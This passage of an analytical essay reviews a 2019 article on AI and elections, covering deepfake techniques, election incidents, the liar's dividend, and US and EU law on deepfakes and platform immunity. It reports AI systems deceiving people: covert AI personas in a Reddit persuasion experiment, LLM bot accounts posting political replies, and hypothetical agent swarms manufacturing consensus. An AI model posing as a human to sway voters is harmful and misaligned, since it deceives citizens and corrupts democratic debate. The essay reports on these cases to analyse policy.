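Manheim and Kaplan also repeat a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that by 2022 most people in rich countries would consume more false information than true. The available measurements are far below that. Researchers who tracked Americans' web browsing found that 44 per cent visited at least one untrustworthy news site around the 2016 election and 26 per cent did around the 2020 election. Browsing records miss what people see inside social media apps, but false content would have to be many times more common there for the forecast to come true.

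### How deepfakes are made

Manheim and Kaplan's account of deepfakes centres on the generative adversarial network, the leading method in 2019, which trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a detector estimates which images in a mix of real and generated ones are real. After each round, training adjusts the detector to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more. If training goes well, the detector eventually does no better than chance.

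Manheim and Kaplan quote a New York Times article's claim that the AI meant to detect fakery "always loses". That fairly describes how the training should end. But this detector is used to train the generator that makes the fakes, and its failure does not prove that a separate detector, trained later on the finished fakes, will fail too.

Diffusion models have since largely replaced this method for images and video. Developers add noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a written description. The user needs no technical skill. Other systems can copy a voice from a short recording. Manheim and Kaplan also mention that OpenAI had declined to release a text generator in full because of possible misuse. The company released the full version nine months later, having seen no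 strong evidence of misuse, and later models write far better.

### Deepfakes in elections

The tools have improved as fast as Manheim and Kaplan feared. They endorsed the journalist Franklin Foer's warning that society was "not so far from the collapse of reality", and added that "[t]he risks are not overstated". Many political deepfakes have appeared since then, but there are few signs that they have changed the result of an election.

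Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, had commissioned the recording, which reportedly cost about a dollar to make. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly denounced it and won with 63 per cent of the vote. Both fakes were meant to keep people from voting, and both made a factual claim that journalists and officials could correct within hours.

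Campaigns also use deepfakes openly. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking words that the real Schumer had given to a news outlet in a written interview. The video is hard to classify as true or false because it combines a real quotation with fabricated footage.

Systematic counts suggest that such cases were a small part of the misinformation in 2024. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation on elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. These counts miss private messages and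 fakes that nobody recognised. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and judged that half had no deceptive intent. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier set out the sceptics' case in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review in 2023. They argued that false content was already plentiful and that demand limits how much of it people consume, so extra supply mostly goes unseen. They also argued that better quality adds little, because a crude fake already satisfies people who want to believe it and a forger can put a false caption on a real photograph. Simon and Altay developed the case in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, after the 2024 elections had largely confirmed it.

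The point about quality is supported by an experiment in which Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans an invented political scandal as a deepfake video, as audio or as text. Many people believed the video, but about as many believed the other versions. The argument about demand is weaker. It fits partisans who seek out flattering falsehoods, but the people who answered the phone in New Hampshire had not sought out the call.

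### Real evidence dismissed as fake

The best reply to the sceptics is that the main harm of deepfakes is to the credibility of genuine recordings. Once everybody knows that a convincing video can be fake, a politician caught on camera can deny that the event happened. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in a paper that Manheim and Kaplan cite. Manheim and Kaplan describe the same tactic when discussing the press but do not connect it to deepfakes.

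Politicians have dismissed real images as AI-generated. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport, although thousands of people had been there and several news organisations had filmed them. In September 2025 Trump said that a video of an object falling from a White House window was probably AI-generated, after White House staff had already confirmed that it was real. He also joked about blaming AI if something very bad happened.

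Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support among participants who had only read about it, but not among those who had seen it on video. The researchers ran these experiments between 2020 and 2022, before realistic AI video was widely available, so video may now be less effective against such denials.

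In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies of deepfake detection, with some 86,000 participants, and found an average accuracy of about 56 per cent, not reliably better than guessing. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the original speaker's about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised AI-generated voices as fake only about 60 per cent of the time. Such results make it easier to dismiss a real recording as fake, as well as to pass off a fake as real. In an earlier British experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a deepfake of Barack Obama left more people uncertain than deceived, and that the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

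This is closer to what Manheim and Kaplan feared than any single fake has been. But "collapse" overstates it, because viewers can fall back on other evidence. The Detroit claim failed because many people had independently recorded the same crowd. A leaked recording of a private conversation has no such support, so voters must rely on the reputation of whoever publishes it.

### AI agents posing as citizens

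The operation that Manheim and Kaplan attributed to the Internet Research Agency is now technically possible. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, coordinate with one another and adjust their posts to the reactions they get, with little human supervision. The researchers worry more about false consensus than about any one argument, because people take cues from what others seem to think, and a few operators could make a fringe opinion look like the view of a whole community.

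Simpler versions already exist. In 2024 Linvill, Warren and a colleague at Clemson University identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to post political replies, most of them in support of Trump and other Republicans. The accounts posted more than 130,000 times that year. The Clemson group later found that a pro-Russian website published more than twice as many articles a day after its operators adopted OpenAI's tools, and that readers found the articles as persuasive as before. AI did much of the work that the Internet Research Agency had needed shifts of specialists to do.

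There is less evidence that such accounts change minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit forum where users reward comments that change their views. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In a draft, the researchers reported that the accounts earned these rewards three to six times as often as human users. They dropped their plans to publish after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment. People visit that forum to have their views challenged, so the rate would probably be lower elsewhere.

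Agents still have to win attention, and most of the Russian accounts of 2016 failed to. One per cent of them supplied 89 per cent of the Russian content that Eady and colleagues found in people's feeds. But a group of agents can try thousands of personas at little cost and keep the few that attract followers. Such a group would also be harder to study. Eady and colleagues could measure exposure only because Twitter had identified the Russian accounts and published their posts. If platforms cannot tell agents from human users, or do not disclose which accounts they have removed, outside researchers will not be able to repeat that measurement.

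## The laws they proposed and the free speech obstacle

When Manheim and Kaplan wrote, US election law dealt with covert influence mainly through disclosure. Campaigns had to report their spending and broadcast adverts had to name a sponsor, but false accounts that posted for free and online adverts bought under invented names escaped both rules. Manheim and Kaplan did not expect platforms, which profit from false stories, to close the gap voluntarily.

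Manheim and Kaplan want new statutes specifically about AI. In the 1990s Judge Frank Easterbrook argued that the internet needed its own field of law no more than horses did, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig disagreed. Manheim and Kaplan side with Lessig and argue for a "law of the AI horse". Their approach has a drawback for elections, because the Russian hackers, the staff of the Internet Research Agency and the people who forged comments on net neutrality needed little or no AI, and a statute that applies only to AI would have missed most of what they did.

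### The proposals that bear on elections

The proposals are in two bulleted lists near the end of the article, one on privacy and one on AI. Manheim and Kaplan call the privacy list a "wish list". Few items on either list are longer than a sentence.

Manheim and Kaplan propose "full disclosure by autonomous actors" as an addition to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Software would have to identify itself as software. This would weaken bots, which gain influence by passing for a crowd of citizens, and it would matter even more for coordinated groups of AI agents. It would not cover troll accounts, because a paid employee with a false name is not an autonomous actor. A label also does not remove the influence of an argument. In the recent election experiments, AI models influenced voters who knew the models would try to persuade them. California passed a law of this kind in 2018, banning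 bots that hide what they are in order to influence a vote, but an operator in St Petersburg has little reason to obey it.

Manheim and Kaplan also want outside auditors to inspect companies that combine and analyse personal data, and want those companies to disclose what later happens to the data. An auditor with access to SCL's records in 2014 might have noticed the purchase of Facebook data, which the Information Commissioner had to reconstruct years later. Audits could also show how platforms rank political content, which researchers now study with dummy accounts and browser extensions. But an audit only reveals how a message reached its audience and doesn't prevent the sender from continuing to send it. Manheim and Kaplan acknowledge that some of their transparency rules might force companies to publish source code, which would undermine trade secret law.

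An opt-in consent rule like the one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would have been most effective against Cambridge Analytica, because few of the people in its Facebook data had agreed to take part. It would be less effective against campaigns that build their audiences from voter files, which are public records in most states, and least effective against persuasion by chatbot, which hardly depends on personal data.

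Manheim and Kaplan's most direct proposal against false news concerns Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. A person defamed by a post can usually sue its author but not the platform. Manheim and Kaplan would limit this immunity for large platforms that fail to take "technologically feasible steps to curb disinformation campaigns", which would give the companies a financial reason to act. But a platform without immunity would be liable only for posts that break another law, such as defamation law, and most of the Internet Research Agency's posts were opinions, jokes and links to real news.

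Another proposal on the list conflicts with this one. Under the state action doctrine, constitutional rights bind the government, not private companies. Manheim and Kaplan want to override the doctrine for constitutional challenges to "AI functions", perhaps by creating equivalent rights in statute. Software that finds and removes disinformation is an AI function. If users could assert free speech rights against that software, a platform might have to carry the same political falsehoods it must curb to keep its immunity.

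Finally, Manheim and Kaplan would limit the market power of AI companies and break some of them up. This would make Zittrain's scenario less dangerous, because no single platform could reach enough voters to skew turnout on its own. But the smaller companies would still compete for attention, and a covert campaign could use all of them.

A rule requiring anyone who pays for political advertising online to say so would best address the problem the paper identifies, but neither list includes one. It is also the remedy most likely to survive in court. In *Citizens United* (2010), which also freed corporations to spend on elections, the Supreme Court upheld sponsorship disclosure by eight votes to one.

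### Why American law protects political lies

Manheim and Kaplan note that the First Amendment protects much false political speech, but they do not resolve the problem this creates for their proposals. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting in 2007 to be a retired Marine and to have received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military decorations, and the Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three.

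Four of the six justices, led by Anthony Kennedy, held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. The government may punish fraud, defamation and perjury, but these involve more than a lie, such as a victim who loses money or reputation. The government needs a compelling reason to ban other lies and must show that milder measures would fail. In this case, critics could expose Alvarez, and the government could publish a list of medal holders.

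Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, who supplied the other two votes, applied a less demanding test and would have accepted a narrower statute. Breyer wrote that lies are more likely to change behaviour in politics than elsewhere, but that prosecuting them there is also particularly dangerous because the government could choose to charge its opponents.

The decision leaves room for some election laws. In 2018 the Supreme Court said it did not doubt a state's power to ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. False polling dates are therefore much easier to ban than false stories about candidates.

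### Whether AI output is speech

Manheim later took another approach with Jeffery Atik, another law professor at Loyola, arguing in *AI Outputs and the Limited Reach of the First Amendment* (2024) for limits on the protection of AI output. If the output of an AI system is not speech, the First Amendment does not protect it, whether it is true or false. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, cite the article for the view that generative AI cannot be a speaker because it does not participate in communication. They also quote its warning that the opposite view would probably prevent courts from treating AI as a product or imposing liability for harmful output, and could give companies "free rein to collect and use personal information".

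That last warning applies to the 2019 proposals, because a free speech claim could defeat a consent rule as well as a ban on deepfakes. Atkinson and colleagues note that in 2023 a federal court temporarily blocked a California law on children's data because it considered that the law's limits on collecting and using the data infringed companies' speech rights.

Atkinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because AI output lacks intention. They argue that a language model predicts likely words without meaning to communicate anything, and that users have at most a weak right to receive text that nobody meant to say. They add that no binding American precedent protects a work made without significant, intentional human involvement. Their examples include a 1983 decision in which an appeals court declined to hear a free speech claim on behalf of a talking cat. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs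 Are Not Protected Speech*, likewise denies that the output is the protected speech of the AI, its creator or its user.

The strongest contrary case rests mainly on the rights of people who use AI. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept that AI programs have no constitutional rights, but argue that people use AI to compose what they want to say and have a right to receive information whatever its source. The Supreme Court recognised this right to receive information in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The precedent is awkward for Manheim and Kaplan because their main example of disinformation is also foreign propaganda.

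Several writers developed this case in 2026. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, argues that most current proposals to regulate AI restrict its output by content and would therefore face strict scrutiny. Under that test, a government must prove that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Barthold expects these proposals to fail it. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected.

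The right to receive information is harder to dismiss than the supposed rights of a machine. But *Lamont* concerned pamphlets that people had written, and no court has resolved whether the right extends to text without a human author. Judge Anne Conway let the chatbot company Character Technologies assert its users' rights in the first lawsuit to raise the issue. *The Listener’s First Amendment* recounts that she was nevertheless "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case then settled, according to Lyons.

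Manheim's answer would not apply to most election deepfakes in any case. Someone who orders a fake video, watches it and posts it is using AI to communicate with an audience, much as a film-maker uses a camera. Atkinson and colleagues concede that protection becomes more likely the more closely a developer directs a model towards a particular output. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, finds that the international right to free expression protects people who share AI output as part of their own speech. A consultant commissioned the fake Biden call in New Hampshire and a party committee published the Schumer video, so a court would have a human speaker to consider in both cases.

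The argument matters more when no human chooses the message. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines a man who tells a system of AI agents only to "take down" politicians who want to regulate AI. The system chooses the targets, words and images. The essay suggests borrowing a test from copyright law and protecting machine output only if a human made an expressive contribution. A state could then ban fully autonomous electioneering, though an operator might escape the ban by writing a few of the messages or approving each one.

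### State deepfake laws in court

According to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws by June 2026, most of them passed in 2024 or later. Twenty-eight states require a disclosure, and in many of these a fabricated advert can keep running if it carries a warning. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes even when they carry a warning.

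California's law, AB 2839, applied to realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received such content could sue. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law with other satirists. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes but struck the law down.

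Mendez relied on *Alvarez* for the principle that intent to deceive does not by itself remove free speech protection. The law also favoured one side of an argument, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and allowed fakes that helped one. California had exempted labelled parody, but the required label could fill the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke". The judge suggested that a narrower law might survive if it covered only lies about when, where or how to vote, or speech that actually caused voter intimidation or interference. It might also help to allow lawsuits only by candidates whom a fake had harmed.

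Enforcement is uncertain even in cases that come close to that narrower category, such as the New Hampshire calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, but a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

Montana's case is more worrying for states that rely on labels. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that the state's law required disclaimers on negative political adverts with AI-generated content. A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers. In September 2026 a federal judge found that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. The order protects only the committee and its treasurer, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, so Montana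 can still enforce the law against others.

Minnesota's ban remains in force, but no appeals court has found it constitutional. The federal appeals court for the region refused to suspend the law in February 2026 because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X has also sued, but a judge ruled that it had not shown any injury, and Minnesota has asked the court to dismiss its amended complaint on similar grounds, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

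These laws have had limited effect on campaigns. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of the adverts they tracked in 2026 did not disclose that they used AI, which they blame on the patchwork of state laws. Researchers had identified more than 200 AI-generated adverts by late October, according to Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

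### Section 230 since 2019

Congress has not adopted the limit on platform immunity that Manheim and Kaplan proposed, and Section 230 has helped defeat a state law. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers, lists briefs that both sides filed in early 2026.

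Courts have narrowed platforms' legal protection in another way. In August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that platforms will now have to fight long and costly lawsuits before they can get them dismissed. The ruling came in litigation over social media addiction and does not make disinformation unlawful, but it could make platforms more cautious about what they host.

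Section 230 may not protect chatbots, because it covers information that somebody else provides and a chatbot writes its own replies. No court has decided whether the law applies to them, as Lawfare points out, and the lawmakers who wrote Section 230 have said that it should not. If they are right, the companies whose products persuade voters most effectively in experiments would be easier to sue than the platforms that Manheim and Kaplan had in mind.

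### Washington, Brussels and the "major event"

Congress has not passed a law on AI in political advertising. The Take It Down Act, which it passed in 2025, covers deepfakes only when they are intimate images published without consent. In 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI, saying its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied regardless of the technology used.

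The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI more generally. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers "onerous" and threatened to withhold funding (Alston & Bird, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that by June 2026 federal agencies had missed several of the order's deadlines, though the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's AI Act. That law concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not elections. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the First Amendment remains the greater threat to the deepfake laws.

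The European Union has gone much further. Most of its regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. Adverts must carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers may target people online with personal data only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions, and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. These rules come close to the consent rule that Manheim and Kaplan wanted, and add the sponsor rule that they left out. The regulation does not cover unpaid opinions that people post in a personal capacity, which is what troll accounts pretend to post.

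The EU's AI Act includes a rule similar to theirs for autonomous actors. It set 2 August 2026 as the date from which chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Satire needs only a notice that does not spoil the work, which is a lighter requirement than the one that failed in California. AI companies must also mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply.

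Manheim and Kaplan expected European rules to spread to the United States, as the GDPR partly had, because American companies would have to comply with them anyway. But Meta and Google instead stopped selling political advertising in the EU and continued to sell it in the United States.

Manheim and Kaplan also doubted that their reforms would pass soon, given the power of large technology companies, and thought it might take "a major event or systemic reconfiguration". They were right about Congress, but 31 states and the EU passed laws even though no deepfake was known to have decided an election. The annulment of Romania's presidential vote in December 2024 was probably the closest to a major event, and the EU had already adopted both of its laws by then. In the United States, a crisis might persuade Congress to act, but judges would still have to apply *Alvarez* to any law it passed.
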